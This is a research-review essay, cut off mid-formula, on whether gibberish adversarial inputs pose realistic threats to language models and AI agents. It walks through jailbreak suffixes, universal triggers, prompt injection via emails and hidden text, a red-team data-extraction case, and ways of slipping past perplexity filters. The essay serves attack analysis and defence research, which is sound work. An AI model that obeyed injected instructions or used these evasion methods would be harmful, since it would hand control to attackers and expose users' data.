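# Whether gibberish adversarial inputs matter for realistic attacks on text models and agents

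## What gibberish inputs are, and who might read them

An adversarial input is text designed to make a language model behave wrongly. Some of these inputs pass for ordinary prose, while others are gibberish strings of word fragments, brackets, stray capitals and scraps of several languages that a human reader can't make sense of. Since about 2018, researchers have used computers to find gibberish strings that make a model insult its user, answer a request it should refuse, or recite a sentence chosen in advance.

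Suppose an attacker adds twenty meaningless tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads) to the end of an email, and they cause an automated assistant to send the reply the attacker wanted. Anyone who opened the email would see that something was wrong, and for years many researchers concluded that such attacks were unrealistic. Others answered that the assistant may process the email before any person looks at it, and that in many attacks nobody reads the text at all. The string's oddness matters only if someone sees it, and who sees it varies greatly from one attack to the next.

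### How a model can respond to nonsense

Software splits text into tokens before a language model receives it. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores give the probability that each token comes next. The surrounding program picks one token, usually the most likely or one of the most likely few, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) explains that a reply ends the same way, when the program picks a special end marker that the model scores along with all the other tokens.

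No step in this procedure checks whether the input means anything. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 different strings of twenty tokens, nearly all of them junk, and the model returns probabilities for every one. If the program always takes the most likely token, the same string gets the same reply each time. Training shapes how a model continues the kind of text that people write. Its behaviour on other text is whatever the trained weights happen to produce, and an attacker can use a computer to search for strings that produce behaviour useful to them.

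In *Talking Nonsense*, an early systematic demonstration of gibberish inputs, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for twenty-token prompts that would make a model output an exact target sentence. They used 800 targets, 200 each from Wikipedia articles, news headlines, corporate emails and a set of harmful strings such as threats and insults. For each target, the search starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens for others that make the target more probable. This requires access to the model's weights (white-box access), so they used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of two open chat models from 2023, Vicuna and LLaMA2-Chat.

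The gibberish prompts made the smaller Vicuna reproduce 81% of the harmful strings, 66% of the Wikipedia sentences, 40% of the headlines and 35% of the email lines. They worked least well on the larger LLaMA2, where the rates were 42%, 30%, 13% and 13%. Success fell sharply as targets got longer. For targets of up to ten tokens, the rate was 91% on the smaller Vicuna and 71% on the smaller LLaMA2, but beyond 22 tokens it fell below 20% and 10% respectively. When the targets were random tokens, the rate was under 3%. So a gibberish prompt can steer a model towards text that is already plausible under that model, but it can't reliably make the model output arbitrary text.

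All four models reproduced the harmful strings more readily than the Wikipedia sentences, even though their developers had trained them not to produce harmful content. Cherepanova and Zou take this as a sign that safety training does not extend to inputs so unlike ordinary language. They may be right, but predictability could also explain the result. The harmful strings were among the most predictable targets for the models, and across the four collections, more predictable targets were easier to obtain.

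The prompts were also brittle. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the successful ones, and stripping the punctuation from the LLaMA2 prompts broke 97%. This is a practical worry for an attacker who has to send text through other people's software, because a program that reformats the message could easily ruin the string.

### Why the strings are less empty than they look

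Gibberish prompts contain some patterns, which suggests that they don't work purely by accident. Cherepanova and Zou's prompts shared on average two of their twenty tokens with the target sentence, and prompts aimed at Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", words that never appeared in the targets. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues had already found in *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) that many ordinary prompts have an unintelligible counterpart that produces similar behaviour in a model, and that these counterparts transfer between models.

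Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, produced 208 such strings for Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public training data. Each string had ten tokens and led the model to write exactly the same continuation as a natural passage did. They then deleted, replaced and shuffled tokens to see what the continuation depended on. They could shorten 73% of the strings without changing the output. They could hardly ever delete or change the last token, which usually connected with the first word of the output much as neighbouring words do in normal prose. Among the other tokens they found keywords loosely related in meaning to the output, and fillers, which they could not delete but could replace with any of hundreds of unrelated tokens. Shuffling the tokens destroyed the effect even when the last one stayed in place, so the order of the others matters too.

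The same team then ran these tests on the natural English passages. On average, they could delete 61% of the tokens and still get the identical continuation, even though what remained was often no longer a grammatical sentence. Models of this kind rely on a few tokens and tolerate disorder in the rest, whether the text is gibberish or not. The largest model in the study had 12 billion parameters, so the proportions may not hold for much larger ones.

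Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger model, GPT-4o, among others in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They garbled short passages by automatic search, using two small open models to check that the meaning was still recoverable, and then asked other models plain-English questions about the garbled text. GPT-4o correctly answered 88% of the questions on passages about invented people and things, against 98% for the clean versions. On simple arithmetic word problems, it answered 53% correctly, against 95%. When the words were simply shuffled and symbols added instead, the scores were 61% and 25%, so the search had found garbling that is especially readable to models.

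These passages are borderline gibberish. They keep many of the original words, and a patient reader could pick out a name or a number. When Duan and colleagues barred the original words from the search, performance dropped sharply. Unreadability is a matter of degree, and some text that a hurried reader would dismiss as random characters is closer to a badly scrambled message.

### Perplexity

Perplexity puts a number on how surprising a text is to a language model. Take a text of N tokens, and let p₁ be the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. Then

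perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) )

which is the same as multiplying the probabilities together, taking one over the result, and taking the N-th root. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the fourth root of 64 is about 2.8. On average the model was about as unsure as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Now suppose it gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.001. The product is one in a million million, and the perplexity is 1,000.

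Perplexity is low for fluent prose and high for gibberish. Cherepanova and Zou report averages of 4.10 for natural prompts, 11.73 for their optimised prompts and 11.56 for strings of random tokens. Going by their formula, these figures are logarithms of perplexities of about 60, 124,000 and 105,000. By this measure optimised text is about as strange as random text, though it may still have some underlying structure. Some defenders filter incoming text by perplexity because natural prompts score so much lower than either kind of gibberish.

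Even a very improbable prompt can make its output predictable. For the smaller LLaMA2, a target Wikipedia sentence had a perplexity of about 1.8 after a successful gibberish prompt, compared with about 6.7 after a plain English request to repeat it. The plain request did better with Vicuna, so gibberish has no general advantage here.

### Where the attacks came from

The first targets were translation and dialogue systems. *Seq2Sick* (2018) attacked sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one text into another, and tried to force chosen keywords into their output. The altered inputs tended to be easier to notice than the altered photographs that earlier researchers had used to fool image classifiers.

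He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, searched for inputs that would draw abuse from dialogue models, including models trained on friendly technical-support chats. The search kept returning ungrammatical strings that real users would be unlikely to type, so they added a requirement that the input be fluent. They then counted how many of 1,000 abusive sentences they could make about as likely, word by word, as a normal reply. Under the stricter of their two tests, requiring fluency lowered the share from 16.7% to 10.2% for one of the technical-support models, and from 29.4% to 9.8% for a comparable model trained on film subtitles. These shares measure probability rather than actual output. When the support models simply chose the most likely word each time, they produced none of the sentences.

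A year later Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found short sequences that cause the same error whatever text they accompany. Three words placed before film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. When six tokens were placed before a user's text, the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, produced explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. The same tokens had a 58% success rate on a version three times the size, though the search had used only the small one. Researchers call this transfer, when an input found on one model also works on another. Some triggers were everyday English words that exploited quirks in a model's training data. The team described the GPT-2 trigger as nonsensical and suggested that future work look for grammatical triggers, partly because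 they would be stealthier.

Attackers can reach commercial systems because inputs found on one model sometimes work on another. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) could only send text to the Google, Bing and Systran translators and read the output. They trained an imitation of each and used it to garble English sentences as far as possible while keeping the German translation the same. Between 11% and 17.5% of the strings that worked on an imitation also worked on the real service. Google translated one mangled line into a clear German threat to bomb the country, and someone who saw only the translation could not have told that the source was nonsense.

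*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made gibberish attacks famous. It studies jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its makers trained it to refuse. The attack leaves the user's request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix, a stretch of optimised text, at the end. It elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, whose weights the team had. When tried on the commercial models of mid-2023, suffixes found on open models succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% against Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% against Anthropic's Claude. Cherepanova and Zou borrowed their search method from this paper.

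### What the attacker has to get past

Whether gibberish inputs are a realistic danger depends on the threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and who might stop them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes five sets of rules under which an attacker might operate, and argues that papers on defences mostly studied scenarios unrelated to any real security concern. Its examples are images, video and sound, but the rules also apply to text.

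Two of the five rules start from material that the attacker did not choose. Under the *indistinguishable* rule, a person must not be able to tell that anything has changed. For example, an attacker might replace a few Latin letters in a supplier's contract with identical-looking Cyrillic letters so that contract-reading software misses a clause. Text leaves little room for such changes because replacing one visible word with another is noticeable. The *content-preserving* rule is looser and allows obvious changes as long as the content survives. For example, a pirate can post a chapter of a novel with odd spacing and many misspellings to get it past copyright-matching software, because readers who want the chapter will put up with them.

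The other three let the attacker write the input from scratch. A *non-suspicious*, or natural-looking, input may be anything that a person would take for real, such as a well-written covering letter containing a sentence worded to win a high score from the model that screens applicants. A *content-constrained* input must carry a particular payload but may look as strange as the attacker likes. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) studies a case in which someone with an ordinary social media account posts text that readers still recognise as harmful but that automated moderation passes as safe. An *unconstrained* input may be anything at all, as when a person alone at a keyboard tries to make a chat model recite a chosen sentence.

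Gibberish breaks the indistinguishable and non-suspicious rules but is always allowed under the unconstrained one. Under the remaining two, it can accompany the content that has to survive. The jailbreak suffix roughly fits here, because the harmful request has to stay in but everything after it can be noise. Gilmer and colleagues allow for payloads where human perception plays no part, such as malware that must still run. A request that only a model has to understand fits the same description.

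They also noticed that the human in these stories may be on the attacker's side, like the people watching a pirated boxing match, or neutral, like the people who come across a compromising photograph posted to harass someone. Only some of the stories include a person whose suspicion could stop the attack, and Gilmer and colleagues had trouble making one of those convincing. They imagined a voice assistant hijacked by a harmless-sounding advertisement, and had to assume both that somebody was in the room listening and that the device would not announce aloud what it was about to do. An attacker who does not mind the announcement has little reason to disguise the advertisement. The same two questions apply to an assistant that reads email: whether anyone looks at the message before the software acts on it, and whether the action itself would reveal the attack.

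### Unreadable, hidden and detectable

People who call an attack "noticeable" may be referring to whether its text is unreadable, hidden, or detectable. Text is unreadable if a person who looks at it cannot understand it, hidden if a person who looks at the page does not see it, and detectable if software can pick it out. In practice, text can have one of these properties without the others, and confusing them leads to mistaken arguments about gibberish.

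White text on a white page can hide instructions written in ordinary English. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper about instructions concealed in uploaded documents, lists this trick along with tiny fonts, text placed off the edge of the page and overlapping layers. The trick works when the software that extracts text from the file picks up the concealed words and passes them to the model with the user's question. Anyone who selects the blank area and pastes it elsewhere can read the instructions. Gibberish in the body of an email is different because the reader can see it but can't understand it.

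Software can detect some gibberish inputs whether or not people would notice them. Some Unicode characters have no width and never show on a screen, but a program can easily count them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends counting them, comparing the raw text with a standardised version of itself, and checking the number of tokens per character, since manipulated text often breaks into an unusually large number of rare or single-character tokens. Both people and software can spot optimised text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) aims for natural-sounding triggers because simple heuristics easily catch ungrammatical ones like those of 2019.

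| Adversarial text | Can a person read it? | Is it in view? | Can simple software flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string in the body of an email | No | Yes | Often, by its perplexity |
| Plain instruction in white letters on a white page | Yes, once found | No | Yes, if it inspects the formatting |
| Zero-width characters scattered through a paragraph | No | No | Yes, by counting them |
| Well-written misleading sentence in a normal paragraph | Yes | Yes | Not by any of these checks |

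An attacker can also combine the properties, for instance by setting gibberish in white type on a white page. Casual readers then won't notice the string, which removes most of the disadvantage of looking strange. Its perplexity is still just as high, so a perplexity check could flag it. A fluent instruction in the same white type would get past that check, but a program that looked for text the same colour as the page would catch both.

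## The case that gibberish attacks matter little in practice

Researchers who discount gibberish attacks usually give one or more of four reasons: people will notice odd text; finding a string that works takes either the model's weights or a huge number of queries; plain-language attacks work just as well and take almost no effort; and software can filter gibberish out. These reasons are independent, and some researchers accept one while rejecting another.

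### People notice odd text

In an early survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) note that changes to text are easier to see than changes to photographs. Because people and grammar checkers easily identify invalid words and broken syntax, they conclude that it is "hard to attack a real NLP system" with such changes. They accept ungrammatical examples only for making models more robust. For a practical attack, they want changes that escape notice and preserve grammar and meaning. They present this as common sense and cite no measurements of what readers notice.

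Other researchers soon made fluency part of the definition of a good attack. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) requires an adversarial example to fool the classifier, stay close to the original text, read as fluent or natural, and keep the same correct label. Without the label requirement, anyone could succeed by replacing "amazing" with "awful" in a review, even though the classifier would be right to change its verdict.

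In a test of six attack methods on classifiers that judge whether a review is positive, most methods fooled the classifiers, but often with unnatural language. The text got worse as the attacks got stronger. With one method, word overlap with the original fell from 34.6 to 15.4 on a 100-point scale as the attack lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.0% to 88.7%. Another method, however, cut accuracy on short film reviews from 78.8% to 30.1% by changing a single word in each.

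In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's output changes. Both were designed to preserve grammar and meaning, but they found that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. People also rated whether the changes preserved meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree", and the two attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70. Judges shown a shuffled mix of real sentences and sentences altered by one of the attacks, TextFooler, told the two kinds apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

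The team then built a stricter version of TextFooler that allowed only very close synonyms, required the whole sentence to stay close in meaning, and rejected any swap that a grammar checker flagged. Judges spotted its altered sentences 58.8% of the time, and the attack's success rate dropped by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset.

That looks like strong evidence that attacks fail once their text has to be fluent, but the team also removed the new rules one at a time to see which mattered.

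| Rules applied to the attack | Success on IMDB film reviews | Success on Yelp reviews | Success on single sentences from film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| All three stricter rules | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Same, without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Same, without the sentence-meaning rule | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Same, without the close-synonym rule | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

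Removing the grammar check raises the attack's success rate by about one point. The rules about meaning account for nearly all of the drop, although they may also have excluded many ungrammatical swaps before the grammar check could reject them. An attacker who alters someone else's review has to keep its meaning, because otherwise the classifier's new verdict might be correct, but one who wants an assistant to forward an email has no original meaning to keep. The 70-point drop is therefore good evidence about synonym swaps but weak evidence about gibberish.

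Grammatical errors are also weak evidence that a machine altered a text. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people swapped words by hand to try to fool a classifier, and 34.7% of their versions had more errors than the originals, compared with 22.4% for the most careful automated attack.

Morris and colleagues did not think every attack had to satisfy every rule, and they gave a pirated PDF as a counterexample, much like the pirated novel chapter described earlier. Some later work applies the rules more broadly. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) presents the same categories of rule as conditions for a "successful and realistic" example, and calls correct grammar essential because a grammar checker can easily detect errors. This reasoning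 assumes that someone runs a grammar checker on the model's input.

### What an honest user might type

He and Glass also required fluent inputs in their search for abusive replies, but for a different reason. They wanted to know whether an assistant could insult a person who asks it an ordinary question.

To enforce the requirement, they changed the quantity that the search minimises. Let x be an input of n words and y an abusive reply of m words. The search looks for the x that makes this as small as possible:

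L(x; y) = −(1/m) × Σ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) + λ × R(x)

R(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log Q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here P is the probability that the dialogue model gives to each word of the reply, so the first term is small when the model assigns the abuse a high probability. Q comes from a separate language model trained on the same conversations, and R(x) is the logarithm of the input's perplexity. Setting λ to 1 penalizes improbable words in the input, while setting it to 0 lets the search use any string. An input counted as fluent only if its words were on average at least as probable as those in real sentences kept out of training.

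The success rates given earlier came from a strict test, which checks every word of the abusive reply. He and Glass also ran a looser test that averages over the whole reply, and there the fluency rule made much less difference. These are the results for the design of model that was easier to manipulate:

| Conversations used for training | Abusive replies made likely, any input | Abusive replies made likely, fluent input only |
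|---|---|---|
| Technical-support chats | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| Telephone conversations | 20.8% | 19.6% |
| Film subtitles | 73.5% | 60.8% |

Honest users could also trigger abusive replies, since fluent inputs could elicit most of the replies that gibberish could. He and Glass trace one of these replies, a threat to kill the user, to support chats in which people constantly talk about killing computer processes. The model had learned that "kill" was a common word without learning when it would be a threat. For the support-chat models, over 70% of the abusive sentences that fluent inputs made likely under the strict test appeared nowhere in the training data.

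The fluency score is only a rough guide to what people would type. Some of the inputs that passed for the telephone models were long strings of repeated words, presumably because transcripts of real speech contain many repetitions.

The restriction makes sense for a study of what honest users may run into, because a string that nobody would type by accident poses them little risk. An attacker types it on purpose, so the unrestricted results are the relevant ones for attacks, and they are higher in every row of the table. Given gibberish inputs, the film-subtitle model produced 6.6% of the abusive sentences when it always chose its most likely word. However, no input made any of the models favour any of 500 strings of random common words.

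### Access and cost

Even if nobody reads the text, an attacker still has to find a string that works, and that can take a lot of computation. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) put the suffix attack by Zou and colleagues at 513,000 model evaluations spread over two models. They estimated that such attacks needed 100,000 to a million times more computation than attacks on image classifiers. They proposed limiting the attacker's computation rather than how strange the text could look, because inputs to language models "are not checked by humans", so making an attack invisible gains little.

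Someone who holds a model's weights can remove its safety training by fine-tuning it (training it a little further), so they don't need an adversarial suffix to jailbreak it. This argument applies only when the attacker is also the user. If a company runs an open model to handle its email, an outsider can download an identical copy and use it to search for adversarial strings, but can't fine-tune the company's copy.

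Attackers usually know much less about commercial systems. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) draws on the experience of people who defend machine-learning systems in industry. The gradients in the title are calculated from a model's weights and used to find promising changes to an input. The paper stresses that a deployed model is one component in a larger system, and that outsiders often can't tell whether their input reached the model at all. Feedback may come late, or other components may have altered it. A search that needs hundreds of thousands of answers is impractical under those conditions, unless the attacker runs it on another model and hopes that the resulting string also works on the target.

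*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compares the usual gradient-guided search with one that picks replacement tokens at random, and concludes that gradients bring limited benefit. This weakens the claim that an attacker needs access to the model's weights, but an attacker using random search still needs a model to test guesses on.

An attack's cost per target also depends on how often the attacker can reuse the string. If a string takes 513,000 evaluations to find and works on one victim, the attacker has probably wasted the money. If it works in 10,000 emails, that is about 51 evaluations per email. But reuse also makes the attack easier to detect. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that optimising an adversarial example costs criminals little compared with building a tool that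 produces varied attacks "with no obvious watermarks". One string copied into 10,000 emails is an obvious watermark, and a defender who finds it once can block every copy.

### Plain language already works

Berlin also asked why defenders should prioritise adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already get through. Attackers can ask the same question, and professional testers of commercial systems tend to favour simple methods. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. The team found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. The paper calls gradient-based attacks powerful but "often impractical or unnecessary", and advises testers to start with simple techniques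 because real adversaries are more likely to try them.

In one of their operations, the team used instructions in a language that was rare in the model's training data to learn the names of a product's internal functions. They then planted instructions in content the model would read, which made it write a script calling those functions. They ran the script to extract private user data. The team wrote all the injected text by hand. An optimised string could have replaced at most one step, and the skill was in knowing how the parts of the product fitted together.

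Bullwinkel and colleagues also observe that hand-written jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than adversarial suffixes do, despite the attention researchers have paid to suffixes. This is fair evidence about hobbyists, who share what is easy to understand and adapt, but weaker evidence about well-funded attackers, who have no reason to post anything. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that experts routinely outperform automated attacks, which are slow and expensive.

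There is less evidence from actual crime, and most of it concerns other kinds of system. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching company logos. This fits the view that gibberish attacks matter little in practice, but these attacks didn't target a language model.

### Filters can catch it

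The last argument is that software can stop an attack even if the attacker has a working string. Jain and colleagues caught essentially all the suffixes they tested by checking perplexity, either over the whole prompt or in short stretches. When they made the search aim for low perplexity as well, the suffixes that had some chance of passing the stricter check worked no better than a harmful request with no suffix.

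The filter also flagged about one in ten ordinary requests. The team considered this far too many to refuse and suggested passing flagged requests to other defences instead. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise reports excellent detection of uninterpretable strings and poor detection of readable attacks. It also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics, which are all common in email, can set off false alarms.

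### The meaning of "practical" in 2026

The current form of this view puts less weight on how an attack looks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 37 papers on prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source hijacks a model. It describes a shift from impractical white-box attacks on bare models to more practical black-box attacks on agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. Twenty-eight of the 37 papers assume only black-box access.

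The survey's counts don't show a shift from gibberish to plain English. Fourteen of the papers use automatic optimisation, and eight of those do so without gradients, through trial and error guided by the target's responses or by a stand-in model. Optimisation has become more practical by the survey's own standard. Wang and colleagues warn that most defences have been tested only against hand-written attacks, which creates a false sense of security.

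They also class payloads as visible when they contain explicit instructions in natural language, and count the meaningless suffixes that optimisation produces as invisible. This reverses the older argument that people will notice gibberish, though the label covers only whether a reader would recognise an instruction. Someone skimming a page might well mistake a line of junk characters for a formatting error, and would be more likely to stop at a sentence telling an assistant to send out passwords. Zhang and colleagues assumed in 2019 that people who see broken text will suspect an attack, and that assumption needs testing as much as the opposite one.

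### What the view has to show

These arguments, if true, imply different degrees of protection. A working filter stops the attack, as does a person who reliably spots the string and can step in. An attack that takes a lot of resources deters attackers who stand to gain little. An easier method doesn't prevent gibberish attacks, but it makes attackers likely to try that method first for as long as plain language keeps working. If developers train a model to ignore written instructions in emails, gibberish may become the better option.

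Each argument therefore has to hold for the particular attack being dismissed. When a user pastes a suffix into a chat window, the only person who sees it wants it to work, so the remaining arguments are the effort of finding a suffix, the availability of easier methods and the provider's filters. When the string is in a supplier's email, the recipient can catch it in time only by opening the message before the assistant acts on it. The effort needed for this attack depends on whether a string found on an open model also works on that assistant. The argument that attackers would use plain language instead requires evidence that the assistant still obeys ordinary written instructions. A filter helps only if someone has installed it, with a threshold that still lets through invoices full of reference numbers.

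## The case that unnatural attacks were dismissed too readily

Other researchers think their field ruled out strange-looking attacks out of habit, without checking whether attackers had any reason to avoid them. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers took the demand for natural-looking text from work on images, and from the need to keep a text's correct label. They did not get it from studying attackers.
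2. Many systems act on text that no person checks.
3. A test that forbids inputs real attackers could use makes a system look safer than it is.
4. Therefore, security tests should include unnatural inputs.

"Unnatural" is a broader term than "gibberish". It also covers messages full of misspellings and stray symbols, which look wrong to anyone but are still readable. Much of the evidence for this argument concerns text of that kind.

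### Where the demand came from

In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make a classifier give the wrong label. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this work had no security purpose. Later researchers turned small changes into a toy problem that was easy to score, because a small enough change can't alter the correct label, so a computer can count the errors without a person checking each picture. By 2018, well over fifty papers on defences had used this set-up, and many presented it as a matter of security.

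Some text researchers adopted the same rule that attacks must be imperceptible. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls this necessary for both images and text, and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) traces the requirement to Szegedy's paper. Both papers acknowledge that imperceptibility is hard to measure in text, and instead measure the distance between the original and altered text.

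Text researchers had another reason for caution, because an attack must leave the correct label unchanged. Changing a single word can make a positive review negative, whereas altering a few pixels rarely changes what an image shows.

The first premise is therefore mostly right about where the rule came from, but it omits that some researchers also based the rule on claims, though very general ones, about what an attacker faces. Zhang and colleagues expected people and grammar checkers to catch broken text. *Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024) quotes a similar argument by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy that effective attacks should produce natural text because many language systems interact with humans. A rule can also be correct whatever its origin, so the more important question is whether real attackers have to follow it.

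### The search for an attacker who has to be subtle

Gilmer and colleagues hold that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should offer at least one realistic example. The strictest of their five rules requires that nobody be able to tell that an input has changed. They looked for a real product, service or system that someone would want to attack under this rule and found no compelling case.

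An attacker who wants a self-driving car to crash doesn't need the subtly altered stop sign that papers on defences often mentioned. They could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Similarly, ordinary forgery looks more attractive than altering a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger amount, which was another suggested attack. A teller who compares the picture of the altered cheque with the transaction will see the mismatch and reverse the payment.

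People who defend studying unnatural attacks concede that subtlety often helps. An attacker can more easily deny a change that is hard to see, and may be able to use it for longer before anyone detects it. But an attacker who can't find a subtle method may still succeed with an obvious one.

This result bears less on gibberish than it might seem to. People who dismiss gibberish usually want an attack to pass for something genuine, not to look identical to some original, and Gilmer and colleagues did find a plausible case where an attack must pass for genuine. In their hypothetical, a group of banned people tries to get one member past face-recognition cameras while guards patrol the area. Any disguise will do as long as it looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. It has to look natural only because of the guards; without them, the group could wear whatever fools the cameras. Anyone who demands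 natural-looking text should therefore be able to say who would be checking it. Apruzzese and colleagues add that the analysis deals mostly with computer vision and with papers from before 2018.

### Attackers who only need to get past a filter

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) make the argument for text in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* They say that researchers have mixed up four uses of adversarial texts: revealing threats to deployed systems (security), measuring how well a model copes with unusual input (evaluation), explaining its decisions (explainability) and enlarging its training data (augmentation). Keeping changes small matters for augmentation, because training data should be of high quality, but someone posting abuse only needs it to get past the filter and still be understood.

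Most earlier papers claimed to reveal security problems but tested their attacks on tasks unrelated to security, such as judging whether a review is positive. Only three of the eleven papers that Chen and colleagues list included fake news or hate speech. Many papers also gave the attacker the classifier's confidence scores, although a person whose post disappears learns only that the site rejected it.

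Chen and colleagues put the attacker's main goals (fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries) ahead of small changes and good grammar. They accept that spam and fake news get a better response when they read fluently, and would sacrifice fluency only when it conflicts with the main goals.

To test this, they assembled Advbench, a collection of ten datasets covering five security tasks. (A later collection of harmful requests has the same name.) They also wrote a simple attack, ROCKET, which misspells or breaks up words and pads the text with unrelated harmless ones. They based its rules on real social media posts, practitioners' experience, earlier papers, competition reports and their own intuition, so ROCKET is an informed guess at what attackers do.

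All the attacks targeted BERT-base, a small language model from 2018 that the team had trained as a classifier. The attacks had access only to the classifier's decisions. The most successful of the five earlier methods was BERT-Attack, which replaces words with others that a language model suggests.

| Text the attacker wants to get through | BERT-Attack success | BERT-Attack queries | ROCKET success | ROCKET queries |
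|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy news | 7.0% | 3,967 | 7.2% | 300 |
| Satirical news | 30.6% | 5,102 | 4.4% | 324 |
| Unverified beauty-product reviews | 43.0% | 1,625 | 38.7% | 219 |
| Computer-generated reviews | 94.6% | 401 | 97.2% | 37 |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 56.8% | 139 | 72.4% | 19 |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 40.4% | 451 | 64.2% | 79 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin emails) | 2.2% | 4,336 | 1.1% | 60 |
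| Spam (Enron emails) | 1.4% | 2,955 | 6.5% | 57 |
| Sensitive company emails | 90.3% | 141 | 84.5% | 21 |
| Emails on financial accounting | 92.4% | 306 | 82.0% | 53 |

ROCKET had the highest success rate of any attack on only four of the ten datasets, but BERT-Attack needed about 6 to 72 times as many queries. On a scale from 0 to 2, people rated ROCKET's altered toxic posts 1.98 for preserving the harmful meaning, compared with 0.35 for BERT-Attack's. Many of BERT-Attack's successes would therefore have been useless to a real abuser, because the altered posts were no longer abusive.

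ROCKET's texts were also very conspicuous to a human reader, but such texts can still pass a perplexity filter. The tweets averaged about 14 words, and the attack added 180 words of padding to each, yet their perplexity fell by 98% on average. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because the language model measuring perplexity had seen a lot of informal writing. The padding seems a simpler explanation, since it repeated one word many times, and a language model soon assigns the next repetition a high probability.

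These results support the claim that someone evading a filter doesn't need natural-looking text. But no method got more than 6.5% of spam through, so the results don't show that unnatural text defeats every filter. The altered posts also had to stay readable for the attack to be useful, so the experiment provides little evidence about gibberish.

### Text that no person checks

Apruzzese and colleagues report figures from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs connected with the 40 domains that phishers imitated most. It passed fewer than one in twenty of them, 9,174 in total, to human analysts.

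Those were the inputs the detector was uncertain about. An attack that makes a detector confidently wrong never reaches an analyst through this process. But strange inputs can also get flagged. The researchers went through about half of the flagged pages and found that most were just different from anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. A gibberish string that only makes a classifier uncertain could reach an analyst the same way.

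Somebody may read an input even if nobody checks it. A phishing page, for example, has to convince its victim after it gets past the detector. People may also step in after the system makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a driver who alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. The misreading would only guarantee that a person reviewed the photograph, so the driver would do better to make the plate unreadable to people as well.

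The second premise is true of many systems, but a strange-looking attack can work only if nobody sees it and stops it in time.

### What a restricted test leaves out

The third premise is partly a matter of logic. Let A be the set of all inputs an attacker could send, and N the natural-looking ones among them. Write s(x) for the chance that input x makes the system misbehave. Since everything in N is also in A,

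(highest s(x) for x in N) ≤ (highest s(x) for x in A)

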